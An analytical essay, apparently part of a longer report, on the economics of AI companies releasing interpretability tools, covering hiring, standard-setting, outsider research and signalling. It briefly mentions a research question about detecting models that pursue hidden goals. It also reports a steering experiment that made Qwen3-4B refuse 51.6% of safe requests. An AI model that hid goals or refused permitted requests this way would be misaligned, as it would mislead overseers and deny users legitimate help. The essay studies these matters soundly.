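Interpretability researchers may also differ in what they care about. In the 2014 survey, respondents wanted more pay to give up publishing if they cared more about recognition from peers and contributing to society, and less if they cared more about money. Very high salaries might attract people who don't mind secrecy. But Anthropic looks for Fellows who are "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems", and such people probably want other safety researchers to be able to use their work.

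### Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies have believed that openness helps with hiring. Apple was known for keeping its researchers' findings secret, but in December 2016 it began to let its AI staff publish. Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who led the company's AI research, said the aim was to attract and retain talent (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's AI director, said researchers expect to publish because scientific careers depend on intellectual impact.

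Public statements like these themselves help recruitment, so a private one is more informative. In an early email to colleagues, which the programmer Willison (2024) reproduces, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". He also thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use the shared work to build an unsafe system. The email is about AI research in general, so it isn't evidence of why OpenAI released its weight-sparse models years later.

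In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. One anonymous researcher called a publishing ban "a career killer", and some people left directly because of the restrictions, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. In August 2026 Fortune reported that, of those who had left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% had gone to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to the talent-data firm Zeki. Zeki's researchers suggested that the tighter publishing rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

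The rules may have mattered, but the timing of the departures is weak evidence that they did. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had described stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at DeepMind, any of which could drive people away. It is also unclear whether the people who left were looking for openness. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models private too, and people may have joined them for money or because their models were ahead of Google's.

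DeepMind continued to release interpretability work under the new rules, including Gemma Scope 2, which came out eight months after the Financial Times report. If the right to publish keeps people from leaving, DeepMind's interpretability researchers should have left at a lower rate than its Gemini researchers, other things being equal. Nobody appears to have published the figures needed to compare them.

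### Anthropic's Fellows programme

Anthropic's circuit-tracing library has the clearest link to hiring, because the two Fellows who wrote it were not Anthropic employees. The Fellows programme pays outsiders to do safety research with an Anthropic mentor. It began in 2025 with plans for 10 to 15 Fellows, who would each spend six months on a project and produce a paper as first or joint first author. Fellowships now last four months. In its latest call for applicants, Anthropic says the programme has had more than 200 Fellows, over 65% of whom have published work from their fellowship. It also says that over 35% of Fellows in past cohorts later joined the company full-time.

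Anthropic also said, in a posting for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, that over 40% of earlier Fellows had received job offers. A later posting for the programme's economics and policy Fellows gave a range of 25% to 50%. These figures show that the programme is a serious hiring channel, but they don't show a trend, because they cover different groups and count offers rather than hires.

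It is also expensive. The stipend is about $65,000 for four months, and Anthropic provides roughly $15,000 a month for computing, or another $60,000. At a hiring rate of 35%, that is about $360,000 for each person who joins, before counting the mentors' time. Anthropic also gets research for this money, but it is evidently willing to pay a lot to see how someone works before employing them.

However, Anthropic might have made these hires even without public releases. It asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job there, so many Fellows were probably keen to join from the start. Their mentors would also have seen how good they were even if the results had stayed private.

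Publication matters more for the Fellows whom Anthropic does not hire. After months spent on one company's research priorities, they can use a public paper or tool to show the next employer what they did. Without it, the fellowship would be much less attractive, and fewer good people would apply. The fellowship may also help explain why the library works on Gemma and Llama. Fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces, not Anthropic's internal systems, so a tool they build will naturally run on models anyone can download.

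### What a released tool adds to a paper

Openness can help a company attract applicants, judge their skill before hiring them, and keep employees who want public credit. Papers are already the main way to attract applicants. They show students which companies do interesting research and let their staff talk about it. They also help a company recruit well-known scientists, who attract others. Tools may reach students and engineers who don't read many papers, and people who have spent months using Gemma Scope may feel more at home at Google. But Anthropic's announcement of its library did not mention jobs, and no developer seems to have published how many people it hired after they used its tools.

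Tools are more useful than academic papers for judging skill, because papers are a poor guide to how well someone will do in industry. In a study of scientists who moved between academia and industry, Boudou found a correlation of only 0.28 between academic and industrial productivity, which means one accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. A working extension to a software library is closer to what an AI company needs its staff to do. Anthropic invited users of its library to find new circuits and extend the tools, and the Fellows posting lists open-source contributions as a strength in applicants.

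When an engineer improves Anthropic's library, Google and Goodfire can also consider that work when deciding whether to hire the engineer. The releasing company has some advantage, since it knows its own code best and may notice good contributors first. But a company could get much of the same hiring benefit by watching what people build with other companies' tools.

How much open release helps a company keep staff depends on their jobs. A scientist who devised a new method gets credit from the paper, but an engineer who spent a year training dictionaries or writing software may have little to show for it if the company publishes only the results. The release of Gemma Scope 2 fits this pattern. After Google's team cut back its SAE research, it had less reason to recruit SAE specialists, but the people who built the suite could still want others to use it.

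Hiring doesn't explain the releases' licence terms very well. Meta's non-commercial licence should help recruitment about as much as Google's more permissive one, since under either licence academics can try the tools and their developers can take credit.

### Whether releases help rivals to poach staff

Public credit also helps competitors identify researchers to hire. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study by Sharon James and Ithai Stern in which companies that more often announced early-stage research successes lost more top executives through voluntary departures. The study covered executives, not researchers, but a researcher who built a popular tool could easily leave too.

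If a company already publishes papers, releasing the tool as well probably does little more to help rivals hire away its researchers. The first Gemma Scope paper lists its authors, so a rival could try to recruit them without having the weights. Leaving out the names would protect the company better, but it would also deny its researchers the credit they wanted.

The greater risk comes from allowing public credit at all, and it varies by company. A company that researchers are eager to join, as Anthropic seems to be, can gain more people than it loses when everyone's work is visible. A less attractive company may have to raise salaries to keep researchers who become well known through their published work. It still has a reason to be open if Sauermann and Roach are right about ability, because it would struggle to hire the strongest researchers if it banned publishing.

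## Making one's own models and methods the common standard

A company can still benefit from a tool after losing the people who built it, if enough outsiders rely on it. In the inequality above, S stands for this benefit.

An interpretability tool becomes the default because other people already use it, teach it and build on it, since no committee sets standards in this field. Each new user makes the tool slightly more attractive to the next, which economists call a network effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is choosing between two tools for a thesis. On its own merits, tool A would save 10 hours of work and tool B would save 14. Each existing user of a tool saves the student another 0.1 hours, for example by answering questions online or publishing results to compare against. If A has 100 users and B has 20, then A saves 10 + 10 = 20 hours and B saves 14 + 2 = 16. The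 student therefore has good reason to pick A, even though B is better on its own merits, and that choice gives the next student slightly more reason to pick A too. B would need 60 users to match A's 20 hours. B's maker could reach that number sooner by giving away things that make B more useful.

Researchers can adopt a default model to study, a default method and a default website, and these can come from different organizations. Google has tried to supply the model and Anthropic the method, while a non-profit runs the most prominent website.

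### The model that researchers study

Google DeepMind stated its ambition openly. In the July 2024 post announcing the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research", as well as to speed up the field as a whole. ("Mechanistic" is the field's word for explanations in terms of internal computations.)

Free SAEs make Gemma more attractive to researchers because they can start using them right away. Researchers who choose a different model may have to train SAEs for it first, which can take a lot of computing. Training the first suite for Gemma took about 15% as much as training Gemma 2 9B itself.

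Publishing research artifacts for a model can steer newcomers towards it, even through a competitor's tool. Anthropic's circuit-tracing library needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model under study. Google had published a set for Gemma-2-2B ten months before the library came out, whereas Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that they trained their own for Llama and Qwen3. Both case studies in their paper use Gemma-2-2B, which was also the only model people could trace on the free version of Google Colab, a service for running code in a web browser. It was also the only model available when Neuronpedia added a tracing page, according to Lin (2025) in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*.

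It is harder to tell whether Gemma Scope changed which models researchers study overall, because there seems to be no published count of interpretability papers by model before and after either Gemma suite. The closest figures come from *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models handle syntax. In that review, 30% of the results are for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and 58% are for BERT or its variants. The review attributes this mainly to BERT's early availability, good performance and suitability for many research questions. BERT became a default long before Google made any SAEs, so a model's early release and convenience may matter more than whether it has a suite of SAEs.

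Neuronpedia's catalogue gives a rough idea of more recent work. Of the 40 models it listed in autumn 2026, 18 were versions of Gemma, 12 were versions of Qwen, and Meta and OpenAI had three each. But the Gemma entries include all ten models that Gemma Scope 2 covers, so the list partly reflects what Google supplied rather than what researchers chose.

The Qwen entries are more informative, because Qwen became popular before Alibaba released a suite. In April 2025 *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, described Qwen-2.5 as not yet extensively studied. By that November, Hanna and colleagues had transcoders for all the dense Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. In April 2026 Neuronpedia began offering a more advanced tracer, built by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, for Qwen3-1.7B (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and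 Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026). Alibaba published its suite, Qwen-Scope, a month later.

If researchers like a model, outsiders will often train SAEs for it themselves. Goodfire and the Fudan team did this for Llama, and David Chanin, who develops the SAE-training library SAELens, did it for Gemma 4. Outsiders' SAEs can cover fewer layers, as with Goodfire's, which cover one layer per model, but their work reduces how much of S Google or Alibaba can credit to its own release.

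Teaching can make a default last longer. ARENA trains people who want to do technical work on AI safety. Its 2024 exercises, which McDougall (2024) introduces in *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders*, taught students to load SAEs with SAELens and look up features on Neuronpedia. The models used in the exercises included several tiny research models and an early Gemma. ARENA later used the first Gemma Scope, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said the course would switch to the new suite.

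Students learn on Gemma in ARENA's exercises, but Callum McDougall, who wrote the exercises, is also the first author of the Gemma Scope 2 paper. ARENA's choice is therefore weak evidence of what an instructor with no link to Google would have picked.

### The method they use

Anthropic has no open-weight model to promote, and its library is accordingly not tied to any one developer's models. Hanna and colleagues designed it to accept transcoders trained with any software. Neuronpedia reports that since January 2026 Anthropic's library has worked with any language model in the widely used Transformers library, provided that someone supplies the transcoders.

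The library also had little competition. Hanna and colleagues knew of only one earlier library for finding circuits of features, and they reported that the largest model in previous open-source work had 2 billion parameters. Their library handled a model with 14 billion. It needed only a single prompt, while earlier software required the user to build a dataset.

Anthropic's file format for attribution graphs has come closest to being a formal standard. Neuronpedia based its specification on Anthropic's original format and wrote a checker that points out errors and missing fields. Researchers at Goodfire and EleutherAI then uploaded graphs of other models. The shared format gives anyone who writes a new tracing program a reason to produce graphs the way Anthropic does.

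Anthropic worked to encourage this adoption. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) says that the company spent significant time helping other organisations understand the method and implement it properly. Meta's researchers had needed a modified copy of the library for their type of transcoder. In 2026 Michael Hanna and Zheng Zhao, the first author on Meta's paper, added support for that type of transcoder to the main version, making a competitor's extension part of Anthropic's standard.

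Usage figures are less impressive. People had made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the launch, and just over 7,000 by early August. The rate fell from more than 300 a day to about 40. Many of the early users were probably curious visitors, and the count excludes researchers who run the library on their own computers.

ARENA provides better evidence that the method has lasted. *New ARENA material* (2026) describes exercises in which students first program attribution graphs from scratch and then learn Anthropic's library. Three of the five exercise sets in a new chapter on alignment also draw directly on Anthropic's research blog. Because ARENA has a link to Google, its decision to teach a competitor's method is stronger evidence than its decision to teach Google's Gemma Scope.

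### Neuronpedia and the joint post

The non-profit Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, whose *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, last updated in January 2025, says there are no plans for the site to make money. In March 2025 Decode published the site's code and 4 terabytes of data under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse them. Decode also maintains SAELens, so the same small organisation provides both the software that ARENA teaches for working with SAEs and the website where students look up features.

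An AI company can be prominent on Neuronpedia even though none can own it. Five of the nine releases the site features come from Anthropic or its Fellows, although it hosts no Anthropic models, and two come from Google DeepMind. Anthropic helps fund the site, which might have influenced the selection, but the company's releases are also among the newest and best known.

A neutral host probably makes it easier for competitors to cooperate. In August 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint post on Neuronpedia about circuit tracing. Their collaboration did some of the work of a standards committee. Four teams shared the building and testing of eleven transcoder designs, which Lin says would have been a burden for a single team. They found that cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used in its original research, generally performed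 best, even with equal numbers of parameters. Ordinary transcoders, which handle one layer each and need much less memory, were not dramatically worse.

Anthropic gained because its competitors tested its design and largely endorsed it. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Goodfire helped present a two-part video course on Anthropic's method. Google gained too, because its Gemma-2-2B was one of the two models for which the group released cross-layer transcoders. The companies could cooperate because a standard model and a standard method make each other more useful.

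Anthropic has also backed a commercial platform, Goodfire's Ember. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a 2025 funding round that was partly meant to develop Ember. Goodfire has since closed the Ember interface, while Neuronpedia has kept growing. Anthropic has funded both a non-profit site and a startup's product, so it seems to care more about having good platforms available than about controlling one.

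### Qwen-Scope and developers who build products

Alibaba is competing for developers as well as researchers. *Qwen-Scope* presents its SAEs as "development tools", and the Qwen team hopes both groups will use them to explore Qwen models. Alibaba gains citations when researchers choose Qwen, and it may also gain cloud customers when developers build products on it.

The paper offers the kind of evidence a developer would want. In one experiment, the Qwen team fine-tuned models (trained them further on examples) and measured how often their answers slipped into Chinese when they shouldn't. With ordinary fine-tuning, 0.81% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers did. The team then used an SAE to find the features for Chinese and penalised the model during training whenever those features became too active, which cut the rate to 0.22%. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the rate fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and two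 comparison methods both reached 0.70%. The SAE method had a clear advantage in reducing unwanted Korean on the same model, reaching 0.07% against 0.22% for the better of the other two.

These results would attract developers to SAEs, but not necessarily to Qwen. The team also tested the training method on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and reports that it more than halved unwanted language-switching in most settings across the three model families. A developer who prefers Gemma can therefore apply Alibaba's method with Google's SAEs.

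Developers can't be sure what Alibaba's licence allows, which weakens the offer further. Google's terms are much better suited to winning commercial users, although Google has promoted Gemma Scope mainly to researchers.

### What the winner earns

Google's licence lets competitors use Gemma Scope, but Google keeps the benefit of Gemma being the standard because the dictionaries work only with Gemma. When Anthropic builds a tool on Google's transcoders, more people use Gemma, so Google loses little by allowing it. A stricter licence would have discouraged some of those users.

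Google gains little when academics study Gemma. The model is free, so they may never pay Google anything, and the benefits are mostly indirect, such as a generation of students who know the model.

Google's wish to keep Gemma the standard was probably real in 2024 and has weakened since, in step with the team's declining interest in SAEs. If Google still cared greatly about this, it would try to publish each suite soon after the model, before researchers had settled on something else. It published the first Gemma Scope about a month after the first Gemma 2 models, but Gemma 3 came out in March 2025 and its suite did not follow until December. Neuronpedia's list for autumn 2026 includes Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and none from Google. In its 2024 announcement, Google said it aimed to make Gemma the best model family in the field, while in 2025 it said only that it hoped the suite would be useful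 to the community.

Anthropic's position is different because its method works on any model. If circuit tracing becomes the standard, Google and Meta can hire people who already know it and apply any improvements to their own models. Anthropic would still have more experience with the method, and it could use outside work without converting it from an unfamiliar format. These gains have some value, but competitors share most of them. Standard-setting therefore explains the release of Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope better than the release of Anthropic's library, even though Anthropic has arguably been the most successful at setting a standard.

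### When the default is a weak method

The student in the example above chose the worse tool for good reasons, and a whole field can do the same. Free dictionaries draw people to SAEs, for example, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways SAEs fail. Some features never activate, some duplicate others, and some change if researchers retrain the SAE from a different random starting point.

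Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs work for steering models. The AxBench paper reported that even simple baselines outperform them, but a later paper found that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The dispute inspired a comic rap, whose lyricist tells the story in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

Attribution graphs have a subtler weakness, which the joint post discusses. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover the helix. Instead, they show many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. Someone who had learned only the standard method could easily conclude that the model had memorised its sums.

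A standard model creates a similar risk. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the models available for study mostly reflect particular research or commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. If most researchers study Gemma because its SAEs are free, some of what they learn about language models may be true only of Gemma.

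So far, methods have been fairly easy to replace. Hanna and colleagues intended their library as a testbed for alternatives to today's transcoders, and say that adding new types is relatively simple. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, featured circuit tracing in mid-2025, natural language autoencoders in May 2026 and the Jacobian lens in July. By November it was promoting explanations of individual neurons, the approach that SAEs were meant to improve on.

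Models seem to stay in use longer. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, was still one of the four models in the 2025 benchmark *MIB*. *MIB* describes it as less capable than the other three and warns that its internal mechanisms may be qualitatively different from those of larger models.

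## Getting outsiders to do the research

A company whose tools have become a standard can also hope that academics and independent researchers will use them to work on its problems, while universities, charities or the researchers themselves pay for the work. This is one reason to release a tool, and the gain is R in the inequality.

The idea goes back to studies of why companies publish papers. Hicks (1995) argued in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge* that companies publish because they need links with other research organisations. Much of a laboratory's knowledge is tacit, meaning that its staff can do things they have never written down. A paper signals that the company has such knowledge. It also helps the company build the technical reputation it needs before other researchers will exchange knowledge with it, which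 Hicks describes as barter.

Follow-on research requires no trade, because outsiders build on work the company has published. But the company cannot choose what they study, whereas it can ask a trading partner for a particular result.

### Why the company still needs its own researchers

Outsiders' free results are of little use to a company whose staff can't tell which ones are right. Staff develop that skill, called absorptive capacity, by doing original research, so the company can't simply replace its team with outsiders. Bostrom credits the idea to a 1989 paper by the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal.

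Suppose outsiders publish 100 findings a year about a company's open model, and 20 of them are both correct and useful. The company's team of six can test 50 findings, so it will identify about 10 of the useful ones. If the company cuts the team to two people, who can test 15, it will identify about three, even though outsiders publish as many useful findings as before.

Google's interpretability team is able to use outside research. To build Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues adapted efficient computing code by Leo Gao of OpenAI, which greatly reduced the computing resources needed to train the tools that span several layers. They also finished some of their SAEs with a method that researchers outside Google had introduced in 2024 and refined in 2025. The method adds a short round after ordinary training, which adjusts the SAE so that the language model's predictions change as little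 as possible when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. Google could have borrowed both ideas without releasing anything, so they are evidence of absorptive capacity but not of a return on openness.

### How the releases draw people in

A free suite of interpretability tools removes a cost that kept many people from doing this research. Training a suite is expensive compared with simpler techniques such as probes, which are small classifiers that detect one concept in a model's activations. Tools that span layers cost even more to train, since doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

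Google also gave outsiders material they can use to look for flaws. For some settings, it trained extra copies that differ only in their random starting point, so anyone can check which features reappear after retraining.

The Gemma Scope 2 paper lists 22 open problems. Some are about safety, such as whether SAEs can reveal that a model is pursuing a hidden goal. Others are about the tools themselves, such as how SAEs compare with simple baselines. McDougall and colleagues also say they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". Intel and HP also published their research problems, but they were prepared to fund the best proposals, while Google offers free tools instead of grants.

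### What outsiders did with Gemma Scope

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), one of the harshest tests of SAEs, used Google's own, Gemma Scope. The team, mostly at Stanford, took sets of 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features and compared ways of making Gemma 2 work each concept into its answers. Another language model gave every answer three marks from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a low mark on any of them lowers it sharply. For example, marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

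| Steering method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking for the concept in words) | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (the Stanford group's own method) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE features | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The scores are averages over the two layers tested in each model. The difference-in-means method takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

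SAEs also did poorly at detecting whether a passage contained a concept. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.695, against 0.942 for the difference in means. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. But when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE score rose to 0.917. A large part of the problem was therefore Neuronpedia's automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Choosing features this way did not improve steering.

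Google got a thorough comparison from people with no attachment to SAEs, along with a public benchmark it could reuse, though Google may have had similar results in private. Wu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since their own method, ReFT-r1, did well. They thank Neel Nanda, whose team built Gemma Scope, for advice on selecting features, an example of the exchange that Hicks describes. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

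In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) of the Technical University of Denmark offered a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the labels were at fault and replaced them. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for features that were active in posts with a particular tag and mostly inactive elsewhere. They then set each matched feature to a high value in Gemma 2 9B and scored the output with the AxBench method.

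On several forums, SAE steering did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, more than three times the original SAE score. Prompting still did better, despite the claim in a subtitle that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting also improved with the new labels, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to a model and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

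Danish foundations funded the study, which offered Google a better way to label dictionaries it had published almost two years earlier. Because Google had published several versions of each SAE, Jørgensen and Hansen could also test whether sparser versions steer better than the ones AxBench had used, which had more active features. They found little difference.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, independent researcher Chopra (2026) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model, a question from Google's list. Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, such as arithmetic or refusing harmful requests. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. But when Chopra passed the activations through an SAE from Gemma Scope 2, the similarity between the feature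 strengths was as low as 0.557.

Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites more than the raw activations suggest, but the SAE's cut-offs could account for some of the drop. In the toy SAE described earlier, a feature needed a score of 4.5 to be active, and the activation (3.2, 3.9) gave it 5.04. If fine-tuning moved that activation to (2.8, 3.5), the cosine similarity between the two would be above 0.999, but the feature would switch off because its score would fall to 4.48. Applying random changes of the same size would help show how much of the drop comes from the cut-offs.

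If the result holds up, developers could use SAEs to check fine-tuned models for side effects. Chopra found that training consistently disturbed some features unrelated to the task. The study gives the lowest similarity as 0.509 in its introduction but 0.557 in its results table, so Google would need to check the work before relying on it, which requires absorptive capacity.

Some useful criticism needs tools that no company has much reason to release. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained their own SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models, and on copies of Pythia whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random model has learned nothing, so its features should look worse. But in many settings, features from both kinds of model got similar results on a common automated score, which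 measures how well a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it is active. The features did become less tied to single words in later layers, but only in the trained models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a problem for the whole field. The title comes from a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found apparent responses to pictures of people. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Google uses a similar automated score to evaluate Gemma Scope 2, so it has good reason to heed the warning. But it would have received this warning even if it had never released an SAE, and R should include only research that the release made possible.

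### A second suite for Qwen

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presented Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite for three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. All eight authors work at Alibaba, one of them also at the Beijing Institute of Technology, though the suite could easily be mistaken for the work of outsiders filling the gaps in Qwen-Scope. When the paper appeared, the code and weights were still to come.

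He and colleagues list three differences from Qwen-Scope. Their suite covers the chat-tuned Qwen3 models that people use, whereas Qwen-Scope covers the base models. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, so others can repeat the work. They read three places in each layer, while Qwen-Scope reads one. The comparison is a little generous to the new suite. They describe it as covering every layer, but for the 8B model it covers only one place in each of the first nine layers.

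In one demonstration, researchers used a single feature to make Qwen3-4B refuse requests. On a test called XSTest, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 68.5% to 95%, but refusals of safe ones rose from 3.2% to 51.6%. The feature affects refusal, but a product that refused this many safe requests would be impractical.

The project needed public weights, public text and 14 Nvidia processors. A well-equipped university could do that without Alibaba's help. The Fudan team's earlier suite for Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence that outsiders can do this, since its makers didn't work for Meta. According to He and colleagues' comparison, the suite covers every layer, includes transcoders and was trained on public text.

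### Bostrom's argument about outsiders and safety

A company might especially want outside help with safety. Bostrom sets out an argument that outsiders help safety research more than they help research that makes AI more powerful.

If a company keeps an AI system secret, outside experts can't make it safer or more capable. Openness might speed up both kinds of work equally, but Bostrom offers two reasons why it might favour safety.

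Outside views should correct more mistakes in safety work than in capability work, because people can fool themselves about safety more easily. A developer soon notices if a system can't do its job, but a false belief that the system is safe may last a long time. Bostrom compares this to the debate over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which epidemiologists questioned flu researchers. The epidemiologists were close enough to understand the work but less involved in it.

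The other reason to involve outsiders is that those with no stake in an AI company will probably put a larger share of their effort into safety than its staff do. Safety is a public good, so a company that improves it gets only part of the benefit, and its staff have private reasons to work on capability. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 10 of them working on safety, and its open releases bring in 50 outsiders, 20 of whom work on safety. The share of people working on safety rises from 10% to 20%.

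If half of the company's 100 researchers already worked on safety, the outsiders would instead lower the share to 47%. Bostrom accepts that openness could dilute the efforts of an exceptionally safety-minded group. But he adds that most groups will probably think they are exceptional, so they could easily use this as an excuse for secrecy.

Bostrom also raises doubts about the outsiders' motives, since capability work may be more fun or a better way to show off skill. Safety researchers may already share most of their work, in which case further openness would mainly help capability research. Safety work might also be harder to divide among many people in different places.

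These objections are weaker against interpretability tools than against full openness, because a dictionary for Gemma reveals little about Gemini. Bostrom himself thinks that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't disclose too much else. It is less clear that the outsiders who use these tools favour safety. Steering and fine-tuning, which three of the studies above examined, are as useful for improving a product as for making it safe.

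### Whether "outsourcing" is the right word

Unlike a company that outsources a job, Google specified very little about the research it wanted from outsiders. The results describe Gemma, not the Gemini models Google sells, so how useful they are to Google depends on whether findings about small open models also hold for large proprietary ones.

AxBench gives some reason to doubt that results carry over from one model to another, even within one family of open models. On Gemma 2 2B, ReFT-r1 scored 0.57, fairly close to prompting at 0.71, but on the 9B model it scored less than half as much as prompting. A developer who had read only the 2B results would have badly overestimated the method. The results for SAEs did carry over, since they scored well below prompting on both models.

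Heap and colleagues also found that in the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, the automated score was noticeably lower for random weights than for trained ones. The gap narrowed in the larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Anyone who had tested only the smallest model would have trusted the score too much.

He et al. are more optimistic. They argue that SAEs find interpretable features in Gemma, Llama and Qwen, so these features probably reflect something general about how language models organise information. That is a good reason to expect SAEs to find features in Gemini too, but much less reason to expect Gemini to share a particular feature or circuit with those models. McDougall et al. list as an open problem whether Gemma 3 4B adds numbers the way Anthropic's researchers found that Claude does.

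Methods should transfer between models better than findings do. Jørgensen and Hansen's labelling procedure needs only an SAE and a set of tagged texts, so Google could try it on any model for which it has SAEs. Outsiders can't do this with Gemini because they can't see its activations. They explore ideas inexpensively on open models, and Google can then test the most promising ones on its own products without telling anyone the result. This helps Google, but it looks more like supporting a field and using its best results than hiring a contractor. Alibaba comes closer to outsourcing, because its customers can use the same Qwen models that outsiders study.

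### Whether free tools steer academic research

Companies that give away tools may gain too much influence over what academics study. AxBench shows how this can happen. Wu and colleagues say they chose Gemma because it had ready-made SAEs, which reduced training costs. Google had also released SAEs for the 27B model, but no public list described their features, so the largest model in the study was the 9B.

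The effect on methods may be stronger. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to rescue SAEs, and Chopra used them as a measuring tool. All three assumed that SAE features are worth looking at. Heap and colleagues had to train their own SAEs to question that assumption, which made the more basic criticism more expensive.

However, many of these researchers could not have done this kind of work without the tools. Chopra, working alone, used nine SAEs without training any. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on a machine with an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers, and could run most of their experiments within a day on a single server. Without free suites, companies and a few rich laboratories would do most of the research on full sets of SAEs, and academia would hardly be more independent.

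Free tools also let people reach conclusions that the developer may not welcome. A company that funds a professor can decline to renew the grant, but Google can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. Wu and colleagues used Gemma Scope to argue that SAEs were not competitive, and then released their own dictionaries, made with rival methods.

The complaint is therefore fair about which models and methods academics choose, but weak about what they conclude. The harm from this influence is hard to estimate because nobody knows what these researchers would have studied otherwise. Some might have trained probes on Llama, and others might have left interpretability altogether. A public funder who wanted to reduce the influence could pay for tools that companies are unlikely to release, such as SAEs for models with random weights, so that checks like the one by Heap and colleagues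 would be as easy as using Gemma Scope.

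## Reputation with the public and goodwill with regulators

Investors, journalists, voters and officials mostly can't judge an interpretability tool by using it, as researchers can, so they have to infer something about a company from the fact that it released one. In the inequality, P is the company's gain in public reputation and G is its gain in goodwill with regulators.

### What a release can signal

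Economists call an act a signal if it reveals a quality that outsiders can't observe directly. Michael Spence developed the theory in the 1970s, using education as the main example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but if studying is easier for able people, a degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful. An act works as a signal only if it costs less for those who have the quality:

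$$c_{\text{has}} < B < c_{\text{lacks}}$$

B is the benefit of convincing others that one has the quality, and the two c terms are the cost of the act for people with and without the quality. Only people who have the quality find the act worthwhile.

Releasing a good interpretability tool is credible evidence of a company's technical skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for expertise in interpretability is worth $2 million to a company. A company with a skilled team can make a suite of sparse autoencoders for $1 million, while one without such a team would spend $5 million on new staff and failed attempts. Only the skilled company will release a suite, so outsiders can infer its skill.

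A large release is also evidence of the developer's wealth. Few organisations could have paid for the computing behind Gemma Scope. A smaller release doesn't prove wealth, since a university team made a full suite for Llama 3.1 8B.

It is hard for a company to show that it cares about safety by releasing interpretability tools. For example, two companies might have equally good teams and each need to spend $1 million on a suite of tools. One cares about safety and values the help to other researchers at $800,000, so its net cost is $200,000. The other doesn't care, so its net cost is the full $1 million. If a reputation for caring is worth $500,000, only the first company releases its suite. If that reputation is worth $2 million, both do, and the public can't tell from the release which one cares. The more the public rewards companies for releasing tools, the less a release shows about their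 motives. Gains from hiring and outside research weaken the signal further, because they give the indifferent company other reasons to release.

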